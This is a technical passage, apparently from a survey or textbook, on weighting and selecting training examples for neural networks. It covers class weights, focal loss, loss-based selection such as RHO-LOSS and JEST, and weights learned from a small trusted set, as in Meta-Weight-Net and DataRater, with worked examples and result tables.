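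But training can take a long time to reach the final state. Xu and colleagues show that a linear classifier's distance from the maximum-margin solution shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. In the meantime, good weights can speed up training, especially if they favour examples near the boundary.

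Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed this early benefit on a small set of digit images, with 100 in each of two classes and ten in each of two others. Without weights, the network separated the common classes by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the rare ones. With inverse-frequency weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, inverse-square-root weights make the network learn all the distinctions at the same speed, which may be why developers often find such weights effective.

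If the classes overlap so that no boundary separates them, the weights have a permanent effect. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, the weights then affect where the boundary runs through the overlap. Any boundary misclassifies some examples, and the weights determine which errors add more to the loss.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the loss. If the loss falls like $1/(\|\theta\|m_i)$ instead of exponentially, a weight of 199 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 199, however large $\|\theta\|$ becomes. Networks trained with such losses were up to 9% more accurate than those trained with the usual weighted loss. Logit adjustment during training doesn't solve the problem, because it adds a constant to scores that keep growing. Wang and colleagues note that it too needs early stopping or regularisation.

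Developers can also retrain only a network's last layer, which has few enough parameters that it often cannot separate the data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the best weights for this case, assuming squared loss and bell-shaped classes. If $r$ is the ratio of common to rare examples, $\pi$ the rare class's share, and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of examples, the ratio that equalises the two classes' errors is

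$$r+(r-1)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

For the moths, with 25 features, the weight ratio that equalises the errors is 397 to 1, about twice the usual 199 to 1. If the averages of the two species are four standard deviations apart, the theory gives an error of 4.7% with these weights, compared with 9.1% after discarding common moths until both species have the same number of examples. With 50 or more features, no weight equalises the errors, and image networks commonly have hundreds of features.

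### Training once on each example

The weights' effect fades only if the network fits every training example almost perfectly, and a language model that trains on each document about once has no chance to memorise it beforehand. Text is also partly unpredictable, since many words could follow "The moth landed on the". The loss therefore stays well above zero, and the model must trade accuracy on some documents against accuracy on others. This resembles the case of overlapping classes, where the weights keep their effect. Even with repeated data, the fading can be slow. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 epochs to settle, while developers usually stop after three or four.

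The number of passes over the whole collection can be misleading. With balanced resampling, the network trains on each rare moth about 100 times before it has used half of the common ones. It may memorise the rare class before it has seen most of the common one.

When training is long, removing an example is different from giving it a tiny weight. Suppose a photograph of a common moth has the wrong label. A weight of 0.001 almost eliminates its influence at first, but $\ln 1{,}000$ is only 6.9, and a large network will eventually fit the wrong label. Removing the photograph prevents this. Byrd and Lipton found the same difference for whole classes, where removing images changed the final predictions and reducing their weight did not. In a single pass, removing an example has nearly the same effect on the model as giving it a tiny weight.

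### Data without classes

Class weights depend on correct class labels, because a large weight for a rare class also increases the effect of mislabeled examples in it. Web text usually has no class labels. A developer can count documents by language or website, but sorting them by topic requires a separate classifier and a decision about how finely to divide the topics. Pages about beetles get a large weight if beetles are a separate topic, but a small one if they are grouped under biology.

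In one sense, a language model's classes are the words in its fixed vocabulary, from which it chooses each next word. Weighting words by inverse frequency would usually teach the model to predict rare words too often, because they are about as rare in the text it must predict in use as in the training text. Rarity also does not make a document useful, because a page of garbled characters may be as unusual as a page in a language with few speakers.

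## Selecting examples by the model's loss

A network computes a loss for every training example, so methods can use the loss to weight examples from any kind of data, whereas counting examples per class requires class labels. Some methods favour examples with a high loss because the network has not learned them yet, while others favour examples with a low loss because a high loss often indicates a wrong label.

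### Favouring high loss

Hard-example mining became common in object detection, where nearly every region of an image is background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) introduced a version in which the detector computes the loss of all candidate regions and trains only on the regions with the highest loss.

Focal loss keeps every region but shrinks the loss of the easy ones. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, define it as

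$$\mathrm{FL}(p)=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p,$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. With $\gamma=0$ this is the ordinary loss, and $\gamma=2$ worked best in their experiments. At $p=0.9$ the factor $(1-p)^2$ is 0.01, so the loss falls from 0.105 to about 0.001. At $p=0.1$ the factor is 0.81, and the loss only falls from 2.30 to 1.87. The gradient of the easy example shrinks about 35-fold rather than 100-fold, because the factor itself changes with $p$.

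For the detector with ten objects among 10,000 regions, focal loss with $\gamma=2$ cuts the share of the total loss that comes from easy background regions from about 80% to about 0.05%.

Lin and colleagues tested focal loss on COCO, a standard object-detection benchmark. Focal loss raised average precision, a score out of 100, from 31.1 with the best fixed class weights to 34.0. On a larger network, it reached 36.0, compared with 32.8 for the best version of hard-example mining. When they combined focal loss with class weights, the best combination gave objects only a third of the weight of background, although objects are far rarer. Apparently, objects need no extra weight for being rare once the easy background no longer dominates the loss.

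### Favouring low loss

Self-paced learning starts with the examples that the model finds easiest. It gives each example a weight $v_i$ of 0 or 1 and chooses the weights together with the parameters:

$$\min_{\theta,\;v_i\in\{0,1\}}\;\sum_i v_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)-\lambda\sum_i v_i.$$

Including example $i$ changes the total by its loss minus $\lambda$, so the best choice is to include exactly the examples whose loss is below $\lambda$. Without the second term, it would be best to exclude every example. Training alternates between choosing examples and updating the parameters, and $\lambda$ rises over time to include harder examples.

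The small-loss rule uses a similar cut-off to remove examples with wrong labels. It works early in training, when the network has usually not yet memorised the wrong labels, so these examples still have a high loss. But a network that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes, so Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which picks low-loss examples for the other.

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, compared several such methods on CIFAR-10 with random label errors. With 40% of the labels wrong, test error was 43.3% for ordinary training, 13.5% for Co-teaching, and 9.7% for a network trained only on the correctly labelled images. With 80% wrong, Co-teaching was hardly better than ordinary training, with an error of 80.7% compared with 83.4%. Co-teaching also needs an estimate of how many labels are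 wrong.

### Why loss cannot tell rare from wrong

Suppose a classifier has to recognise which of 20 languages a web page is written in. Partway through training, four pages have the losses below.

| Page | Label | Probability of the label | Loss | High-loss rule | Low-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: English news report | English | 0.99 | 0.01 | Skip | Train |
| Rare: Swahili recipe | Swahili | 0.05 | 3.0 | Train | Skip |
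| Mislabelled: Danish weather forecast | Norwegian | 0.05 | 3.0 | Train | Skip |
| Random characters | English | 0.05 | 3.0 | Train | Skip |

The Swahili recipe is the only page the classifier can learn much from. The high-loss rule selects it, but also selects the mislabelled page and the random characters. The low-loss rule avoids those two, but it also skips the recipe and selects a page the classifier already recognises. Changing the cut-off or using a smooth weight such as focal loss doesn't help, because any rule based on the current loss alone has to treat the three high-loss pages in the same way.

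Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, point out this contradiction between methods for wrong labels and methods for rare classes. They argue that correcting a biased training set is ill-defined without specifying an unbiased test set. For example, 20 pages labeled "Norwegian" might look Danish. They could be Danish pages with wrong labels, or Norwegian pages in a style the collection otherwise lacks. The training data would be identical in both cases, but the right weights would differ. A few pages with checked labels can settle the question, which is why Ren and colleagues base their method on a small trusted set.

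### Following an example through training

Some methods look for more evidence in how the predictions change during training. Pleiss and colleagues use the margin, which is the score of an example's given label minus the highest score of any other label. It is negative when the network prefers another label. They average it over $T$ epochs:

$$\mathrm{AUM}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(s_y^{(t)}-\max_{k\neq y}s_k^{(t)}\Big).$$

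AUM stands for "area under the margin". Training on similar examples tends to raise the margin of a correctly labelled example. As the classifier learns from other Swahili pages, the recipe's margin might go from −3 to 0, 3 and 4, an average of 1. The Danish forecast is mislabelled "Norwegian", and each correctly labelled Danish page pushes the prediction away from that label. Its margin might go from −3 to −5 and −4, then rise to 0 as the network memorises the page, an average of −3. The two pages had the same loss at the first measurement, but their average margins differ by 4.

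To find a cut-off, Pleiss and colleagues add a fake class and move a random sample of the training examples into it. These examples have nothing in common that separates them from the rest, so the network can only memorise their labels, as it does with wrong labels. The method then removes any example outside the fake class whose average margin is at or below the 99th percentile of the fake class's margins. A second run with a different sample checks the examples that were in the fake class in the first. Each run stops about halfway through normal training, before the network memorises much, so the two together take about as much compute as training one network.

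On Clothing1M, the collection labelled from online sellers' text, this reduced the error from 33.5% to 29.6% in 2020. The method removed 10.7% of the images, far below the estimated 38.5% with wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, whose labels are mostly right, removing 13% of the images still reduced the error from 33.0% to 31.8%. On ImageNet it removed 2.7% of the images and made almost no difference.

Systematic errors probably explain some of the wrong labels that Pleiss and colleagues' method leaves in Clothing1M. If 40% of Danish pages are labelled "Norwegian", the network learns to give "Norwegian" a probability of about 0.4 on every Danish page. Only about one example in 21 belongs to the fake class, so the margins used to set the cut-off are much lower, and the wrong labels pass it. When Pleiss and colleagues gave 40% of the images in each CIFAR-10 class the label of the next class, their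 method only reduced the error from 43.7% to 41.3%, while the best competing method reached 16.0%.

The average margin can also fail on the other pages in the table. If the collection has only three Swahili pages, the network may have to memorise them one by one, and they will look much like mislabelled pages. The random characters may pass the cut-off, because a page that gets about the same score for all 20 languages has a margin near zero. The method needs many passes through the data, so it does not suit a language model trained on each document only once.

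### Reducible loss

A second model can help to distinguish what the network has not learned yet from what it cannot learn. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, set aside part of the data as a held-out set $H$ and look for the training example that would most improve predictions on it. Trying every candidate would take far too long, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. If $D$ is the data the network has trained on so far, adding the example $(x,y)$ changes the log-probability of the held-out labels by

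$$\ln p(y\mid x,D,H)-\ln p(y\mid x,D)=\ell(y\mid x;D)-\ell(y\mid x;D,H).$$

Training on an example therefore improves prediction of the held-out set $H$ by the same amount that training on $H$ improves prediction of the example. That amount is the example's loss under the current network minus its loss under a network trained on both $D$ and $H$. The second network would need constant updating, so Mindermann and colleagues replace it with a small model trained once on $H$ alone. The resulting difference is called the reducible loss, and the method is called RHO-LOSS.

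These shortcuts make the scores less exact. On handwritten digits, the final scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the most faithful version that Mindermann and colleagues could compute.

The table applies the method to the same four pages. For two of them, the answer depends on what the held-out set contains.

| Page | Current loss | Held-out model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
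| English news report | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Danish forecast labelled "Norwegian", if such errors are random | 3.0 | 4.6 | −1.6 |
| The same forecast, if 40% of held-out Danish pages have this wrong label | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Random characters | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Swahili recipe, if the held-out set has many Swahili pages | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| The same recipe, if it has almost none | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

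Selecting by reducible loss filters out random characters and random label errors, because no amount of other data makes them predictable. It can still select systematic errors that also appear in the held-out set. It also misses useful rare examples unless the held-out set has enough similar ones to learn from, and a random sample of the pool has few.

Mindermann and colleagues kept all the images of 20 CIFAR-100 classes and only 6% of those in the other 80. Selection by high loss picked more images from the small classes than random selection did, while RHO-LOSS picked somewhat fewer. Picking fewer is reasonable if those classes are just as rare when the network is used, but not if the network should do equally well on every class. In that case, they suggest training the held-out model on unbiased data, which again requires a trusted set.

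The table compares the rules by final accuracy on several datasets. At each training step, the rule ranked ten times as many examples as needed, and the network trained on the top tenth.

| Examples selected | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with 10% random labels | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 87% | 85% | 70% |
| Highest current loss | 90% | 28% | 65% |
| Lowest held-out loss | 60% | 62% | 48% |
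| Highest reducible loss | 91% | 91% | 72% |

Selecting examples with high loss works well when the labels are clean but poorly when a tenth of them are random, because the tenth of examples with the highest loss are then mostly mislabeled. Selecting examples with low held-out loss avoids these errors but keeps choosing examples the network has already learned.

### The cost of scoring

On Clothing1M, RHO-LOSS needed on average 18 times fewer training steps than random selection to reach the same accuracy, but only 2.7 times less computation. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as computing a loss and a gradient, so scoring ten candidates for each one used adds about 3.3 times the work of the training step. Mindermann and colleagues argue that spare machines can do the scoring in parallel, which saves time even if it does not save much computation.

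Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, found no saving for a language model. They trained a 120-million-parameter version of BERT for a fixed time on one processor. That time included scoring the examples but not preparing the held-out model. In every run, the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, had fallen to its final value by the end. Networks usually reach their best results only then, so comparing a new method with an ordinary run that is still in progress exaggerates the speed-up.

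After 24 hours, the loss on new text was 2.10 with ordinary training, 2.16 with RHO-LOSS and 2.18 with selection by high loss. In a separate 12-hour test, Kaddour and colleagues did not count the time that either selection method spent scoring examples. RHO-LOSS then reached a slightly lower loss than ordinary training (2.19 compared with 2.21), but its model did slightly worse on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

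The results differ partly because of the accounting, but probably also because of the data. Clothing1M has many wrong labels and the network passes over it repeatedly, so training can skip many examples. BERT made less than one pass through its web text, so most of the text was still new to it.

### Choosing image–text batches together

Selecting examples by reducible loss has produced larger savings on images with captions. In *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) introduce JEST, a method that selects whole batches by the difference between the two losses, which they call "learnability".

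These models learn to match each image in a batch with its own caption and not with the others, so a pair's loss depends on the rest of the batch. For example, a photograph of a moth is easier to match among cars than among other moths. JEST first picks 2,048 pairs based on their individual learnability. It then scores the remaining candidates in combination with the pairs already in the batch, adds another 2,048, and repeats this until it has 32,768. Each pick is a random draw that favours high scores.

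JEST also trains the second model, called the reference model, on cleaner data. Mindermann and colleagues used a sample of the same noisy data, while Evans and colleagues used about 100 million pairs that had passed strict filters for image quality, text quality and how well the image and text matched. A pair therefore scores high when its loss is high under the learner but low under a model trained on good data.

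Training on random batches from a pool of about a billion pairs took three billion examples, counting repeats. JEST reached the same performance after one billion examples when it discarded 80% of the candidates and after 0.67 billion when it discarded 90%. Selecting pairs by high loss alone gave smaller gains, which disappeared sooner as the selection became stricter.

The best version, JEST++, used a reference model trained on about 600 million more curated pairs. The table compares it with SigLIP, a leading model of the same size trained on random batches. ImageNet measures classification without task-specific training, and COCO here measures how often the model finds the right caption for an image.

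| Model | Examples seen | Computation per step | Total computation | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 40 billion | 100% | 100% | 76.7% | 65.2% |
| JEST++ | 4 billion | 233% | 23% | 76.9% | 70.3% |
| Flexi-JEST++ | 4 billion | 110% | 11% | 75.8% | 68.0% |

Flexi-JEST++ scores the images at a lower resolution and trains on half of each batch at that resolution, which nearly eliminates the extra computation. The totals are the number of examples times the computation per step, so they exclude the computation used to train the reference model, which a developer can spread over several training runs.

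Much of JEST's benefit depends on the reference data. In an earlier comparison, JEST improved results by 2.7% with a strictly filtered reference set but by only 0.3% with a loosely filtered one. However, the reference set doesn't have to cover everything. JEST++ did better than ordinary training on six of eight tests, even though its reference model did worse than ordinary training on six of eight.

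JEST++ also made separate filtering of the pool unnecessary. Without an initial filter, ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.6% to 69.4% with random batches, but only from 76.9% to 76.7% with JEST++. Someone still has to decide what belongs in the reference set, and examples of a rare subject missing from it will tend to get low scores.

### Weighting by loss in language-model pretraining

Extending reducible loss to language models requires another model to score the text. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) uses a small proxy model for this. *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining* (Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2025) needs no second model because it uses only the losses that training already computes, so it adds almost no overhead.

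Their best rule reduces the weight of low-loss documents without singling out the highest losses. It rescales the losses to values $h_i$ between −1 and 1, then sets

$$s_i=\min(h_i+1,\,1),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{s_i/r}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/r}}.$$

Every document in the upper half of the range gets the same weight, and the weight falls smoothly in the lower half. The number $r$ starts high, which makes the weights nearly equal, and decreases as the losses become more informative. In a batch with the four pages from the table and $r=0.5$, the easy page would get 4% of the weight and the other three 32% each. Without weighting, each page would get 25%. The rule does not distinguish rare pages from bad ones, but the cap limits how much influence a bad page can gain.

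Sow and colleagues prove that, in the cases they analyse, reducing the weight of low-loss examples improves the guaranteed speed of training, as long as no example gets more than twice its usual weight. But they assume that a single set of parameters can fit every example as well as possible, so the proof does not cover examples that contradict each other.

They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb and a 7-billion-parameter model on about 175 billion. Average scores over 19 tests rose from 46.6% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 51.1% for the larger one, which improved on 14 of the tests. It probably matters that FineWeb is already filtered, because filtering removes much of the garbled text that a high-loss rule would otherwise favour.

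The gains were uneven across sources. On a model with about 300 million parameters, the average loss over seven sources fell from 3.13 to 3.10, but the loss on computer code rose from 1.66 to 1.72. Code already had the lowest loss, so the rule presumably reduced its weight. A low loss can mean that the model has learned a text well or that the text is easy to predict. Code is full of predictable symbols even where its logic is hard.

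In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li and colleagues weight whole sources in the opposite direction, favoring those with lower loss. Each source's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of its average loss, so a source with a quarter of the loss gets twice the weight. In their mix of general knowledge and mathematics, this gave mathematics two to three times the weight of general text. It worked about as well as the fixed doubling they had found by trial and error. Both rules can help because one compares individual documents and the other compares sources, whose typical losses differ for reasons unrelated to how much the model has left to learn. *ToReMi* (2025) adjusts weights during training by topic, a level between documents and sources.

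### Keeping the middle of each source

Comparing examples only with others from the same source avoids this problem. *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (Li, Song and Wang, 2026) does this for models that forecast series such as temperatures or traffic. Each training example is a window of past values and the values that follow. Neighbouring windows overlap. Many windows only repeat a daily cycle, while others contain a sudden jump that can't be predicted from past values.

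The method uses a trained forecaster to compute the loss of every window once. It then ranks the windows by loss within each source and keeps the middle of the ranking, for example by dropping the lowest and highest 10%. Low-loss windows would change the model very little, since a small error usually produces a small gradient. High-loss windows have large gradients, but updates that follow them may not help on other data.

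The pool had 4.64 million series from over 100 sources. The table gives forecasting errors (lower is better) on 91 tasks, relative to a simple forecast that repeats the last season.

| Model | All windows | Middle 80% | Random 80% | Middle 40% | Random 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.796 | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Moirai | 1.017 | 1.005 | 1.022 | 1.050 | 1.026 |
| TimesFM | 0.813 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.821 | 0.833 |

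Keeping the middle 80% of windows gave slightly better forecasts than using all of them. Keeping only 40% gave no improvement, and for Moirai it was worse than keeping a random 40%. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so selection did not reduce training compute. Scoring adds one forward pass per window, but the scores can be reused for other models.

Favouring examples with moderate loss did not work as well for language models. When Sow and colleagues gave these documents the most weight, the average loss on new text was 3.19, worse than the 3.13 from equal weights. The time-series pool may have had more unpredictable examples to remove than their web text. Dropping the top of the ranking also removes rare but useful patterns along with the noise. In the language example, the rule would discard the Swahili recipe as well as the random characters.

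Small forecasters can score windows for larger ones of the same design, since they rank the windows almost identically. Scores transfer less reliably between designs. The rank correlation between TimesFM's losses and those of a small Chronos-Bolt model was 0.83, and training on the windows selected by TimesFM's losses improved Chronos-Bolt's forecasts. For a small Moirai model, the correlation was 0.25, and training on TimesFM's selection gave slightly worse results than training on all the data.

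## Learning the weights from a small trusted set

A Swahili recipe and a mislabelled Danish forecast can have the same loss, but training on the recipe should improve a classifier's predictions on checked Swahili pages, while training on the forecast should worsen its predictions on checked Danish ones. With a small trusted set of such pages, the training software can estimate this effect for each example and set its weight accordingly.

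### Two nested optimisations

Let $L_V(\theta)$ be the average loss on the trusted set. The best weights solve

$$w^*=\arg\min_{w\ge 0} L_V\big(\theta^*(w)\big),\qquad \theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta).$$

In this bilevel optimisation, the inner problem, on the right, is to train a network with given example weights. The outer problem is to choose the example weights so that the trained network does as well as possible on the trusted set.

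Every choice of weights has its own trained network $\theta^*(w)$, so testing even one small change means training again from the start. Finding the effect of each of a million weights by trial would take a million extra training runs. There is a formula for the derivative, which Das, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, give for weights on whole sources. For single examples it becomes

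$$\frac{\partial L_V}{\partial w_i}=-\frac1N\,\nabla L_V(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^*),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. For a network with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries. The formula also holds only at $\theta^*$, so the network has to finish training again after every change of weights.

Positive weights on the training examples also hardly change the final state of a network that fits all of them, so the derivative with respect to those weights is almost zero. Most practical methods therefore measure the weights' effect over one or a few training steps.

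### One trial step

Ren and colleagues look one step ahead. Their method does the following for each minibatch:

1. Give every training example a provisional weight $\epsilon_i=0$.
2. Take a trial step, $\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\theta-\alpha\sum_i\epsilon_i\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. With all weights at zero the parameters do not move, but the software records how they would move if the weights changed.
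3. Compute the loss of a batch of trusted examples at $\hat\theta$.
4. Differentiate that loss with respect to each $\epsilon_i$ and reverse the sign, so that a positive number means the example would help.
5. Set negative numbers to zero.
6. Divide by the total so that the weights sum to one. If they are all zero, leave them at zero.
7. Return to the original parameters and take the real step with these weights.

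The derivative in the fourth step is a meta-gradient, because it passes through a training step. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L_V(\hat\theta(\epsilon))}{\partial\epsilon_i}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=\nabla L_V(\theta)\cdot\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial\epsilon_i}=-\alpha\,\nabla L_V(\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta).$$

Each weight is therefore proportional to the dot product of the example's gradient with the trusted-set gradient, or zero if that product is negative. Suppose a network has two parameters and the trusted-set gradient is (1, 0).

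| Example's gradient | Dot product with (1, 0) | After setting negatives to zero | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| (−1, 3) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, −2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The weighted gradient is (1.7, 0.4), while the plain average of the three is (0.5, 0.67). For a small step, the reduction in trusted loss is proportional to the first component, so weighting makes the reduction 3.4 times as large. The third example gets the same weight as one with gradient (0.5, 0) would, because gradient components in directions that do not affect the trusted loss add nothing to the dot product.

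Within one layer of a simple network, the dot product of two examples' gradients is the similarity of their inputs to the layer multiplied by the similarity of their error signals, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Suppose the language classifier gives both the mislabelled forecast and a checked Danish page a probability of 90% for Danish and 5% for Norwegian. For those two scores, the error signals are (0.9, −0.95) for the forecast, labelled "Norwegian", and (−0.1, 0.05) for the checked page. The dot product of these error signals is −0.14. Since the two pages have similar inputs to the layer, the gradient dot product is also negative and the forecast gets no weight.

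The recipe and a checked Swahili page that is equally hard for the classifier both have an error signal of −0.95 on the Swahili score, so the product of the two signals is positive. A page of random characters resembles no checked page, so its dot product should be close to zero. The trusted set thus separates three pages that had the same loss.

The extra passes through the network make training take about three times as long.

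### How much the weights helped

Ren and colleagues first trained a small network to tell handwritten fours from nines. The training set had 5,000 images, with up to 200 nines for every four, and the trusted set was ten of these images, balanced between the two digits. With weights learned from the trusted set, the error rate rose by only about 2% at a ratio of 200 to 1. It rose much more with inverse-frequency weights, balanced resampling and hard-example mining.

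They also made 40% of the labels wrong in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In one version, the errors were spread over all classes, and the trusted set had 1,000 images. In the other, all the mislabeled images were assigned to a single "background" class, and the trusted set had ten images per class. The table gives accuracy on new images.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, spread | CIFAR-100, spread | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
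|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.0% | 50.7% | 59.5% | 37.8% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 58.0% | 69.5% | 36.6% |
| Ordinary, then more training on the trusted images | 78.7% | 54.5% | 82.8% | 54.2% |
| Learned weights | 86.9% | 61.3% | 86.7% | 59.3% |

Random weights did almost as well as learned ones on CIFAR-10 when the label errors were spread out. About half the examples in each minibatch got a random weight of zero, which probably made it harder for the network to memorise wrong labels. Random weights helped much less when the errors were systematic, and much of the gain then came from simply having trusted images. Stopping ordinary training early and then continuing on the trusted images gave 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.5 points below the learned weights.

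Learned weights have the greatest advantage over continued training on the trusted images when the trusted set is tiny. With background errors on CIFAR-10, using only 15 trusted images in total to learn the weights lowered accuracy by about 2%, and using more than 100 gave no further improvement. Continued training caught up at about 1,000 trusted images.

*Reimplementation of Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Patil, Boardley and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 10,015 images of skin lesions, with three trusted images for each of seven diagnoses. The method did much better than ordinary training or weighted sampling, but scored below the 78% needed for the top ten in a 2018 competition on the same task.

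### Learning a curve instead of separate weights

Ren and colleagues' method computes new weights at each step from one small batch of trusted examples, so the weights fluctuate. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) instead learns a weighting function $\mathcal V(\ell;\Theta)$, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units that takes an example's loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1.

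Training still uses a trial step and the trusted loss, but the meta-gradient now changes the function's parameters:

$$\Theta\leftarrow\Theta+\frac{\alpha\beta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\nabla L_V\cdot\nabla\ell_j\big)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal V(\ell_j;\Theta)}{\partial\Theta}.$$

Here $n$ is the size of the minibatch, $\beta$ is the step size for the function, and the trusted gradient is computed after the trial step. The dot product is nearly the same as before, but it now raises or lowers the curve at the example's loss. If most examples with a loss near 3 have gradients that oppose the trusted set's, the curve falls there, and later examples with that loss get less weight.

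The relation between an example's loss and its learned weight depends on what is wrong with the data. Shu and colleagues found that the weight rose with the loss when some classes were rare, as in focal loss, but fell with 40% random label errors, as in self-paced learning. On Clothing1M, whose labels come from online sellers, the weight rose and then fell, so moderately hard images counted most. Accuracy on Clothing1M increased from 68.9% to 73.7% with 7,000 trusted images.

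The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 with randomly wrong labels and 1,000 trusted images.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Ren and colleagues' weights | Learned curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 73.0% | 78.8% |
| 40% | 51.1% | 60.8% | 67.7% |
| 60% | 30.9% | 48.2% | 58.8% |

Both methods lowered accuracy when all the labels were correct, although the curve lowered it much less. So a developer who doesn't know whether the labels are bad should compare either method with ordinary training.

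Because the curve depends only on the loss, it discards some of the information in the separate dot products and cannot learn that one class is often mistaken for another. When Shu and colleagues switched 40% of CIFAR-100's labels to similar classes, a method that estimated these confusions from the trusted set reached 62.2% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the curve. A later method, *CMW-Net* (2022), uses an example's class as well as its loss.

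### DataRater

A scorer that reads the example itself can distinguish two documents with the same loss. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, trained such a scorer at Google DeepMind for language-model data. It is a transformer with 50 million parameters that reads a whole passage and gives it a score $\phi(x)$. Within a minibatch $B$, the weights are

$$w(x)=\frac{e^{\phi(x)}}{\sum_{x'\in B}e^{\phi(x')}}.$$

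The scorer learned from eight language models with 400 million parameters each. In every round, each model took two weighted training steps. The software then measured the model's loss on held-out text and differentiated it back through both steps to compute an update to the scorer's parameters. Calian and colleagues applied the average of the eight updates to the scorer. They also restarted the language models from time to time so that the scorer learned from models at different stages of training.

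The held-out text was a separate part of the same dataset, with the same junk in it, rather than a trusted set that had been checked. The scorer therefore learned which documents help a model learn to predict that dataset sooner. This can still filter out junk, because training on one page of random characters does not help a model predict another.

After training, the scorer filters passages instead of weighting them. To discard 75% of the passages, the software scores 512 and keeps the top 128 as a minibatch. For a language model with one billion parameters, this adds about 7% to the computation, since the scorer is small and needs only a forward pass. Given the overall distribution of scores, the software can filter each document separately, which suits running on many machines at once.

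Calian and colleagues trained a separate scorer for each of the Pile (a loosely filtered mix of sources), C4, and C4/noclean (a less filtered version of C4). Using a 50-million-parameter model, they tried discarding 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of each dataset. Discarding 75% of the Pile, 50% of C4/noclean and 10% of C4 worked best, and these shares were also best for models of up to one billion parameters. The table shows results for the billion-parameter models without and with filtering. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage.

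| Dataset | Discarded | Loss on its own held-out text | Loss on Wikipedia | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 2.08 → 2.03 | 2.35 → 2.24 | 41.5% → 46.2% | 43.2% → 44.9% |
| C4/noclean | 50% | 1.64 → 1.59 | 3.01 → 2.99 | 35.0% → 36.9% | 38.3% → 36.0% |
| C4 | 10% | 2.64 → 2.63 | 2.95 → 2.97 | 50.3% → 50.8% | 42.1% → 43.2% |

Filtering improved 73 of 84 results across three datasets, four model sizes and seven measures. With filtering, a billion-parameter model needed up to 46.6% less computation to match the result without filtering, including the computation used for scoring. The gains were small and mixed on C4, which had already been cleaned with rules.

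The saving does not account for training the scorer, which took about 58.4% of the computation needed to train a billion-parameter model. Even at the largest saving, a developer would have to train two such models to save computation overall. Training a single much larger model could also offset the scorer's computation if the saving holds at that size.

C4's hand-written rules helped much more on HellaSwag than DataRater's learned filter did. In the table, the model trained on ordinary C4 scored 50.3%, compared with 36.9% for the model trained on C4/noclean with DataRater. However, DataRater's objective was to predict the uncleaned text of C4/noclean, and a cleaner held-out set might have given a better filter.

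Many of the low-scoring Pile passages were clearly bad, with problems such as garbled characters, scanning errors and long lists of numbers. The scorer also gave low scores to non-English text. The Pile is over 97% English, so learning another language hardly reduces the average held-out loss. A filter trained this way can make rare subjects even rarer.

The filter depends on the held-out data. When Calian and colleagues used conversations that people had chosen as the held-out data, the scorer strongly favoured forums and podcasts. *SkillRater* (2026) trains separate scorers for understanding images, reading the text in them, and science and mathematics. *Alchemist* (2025) applies a similar method to image generators and gives its scorer information about the whole minibatch, since some random batches are better than others.

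### Differentiating through a whole training run

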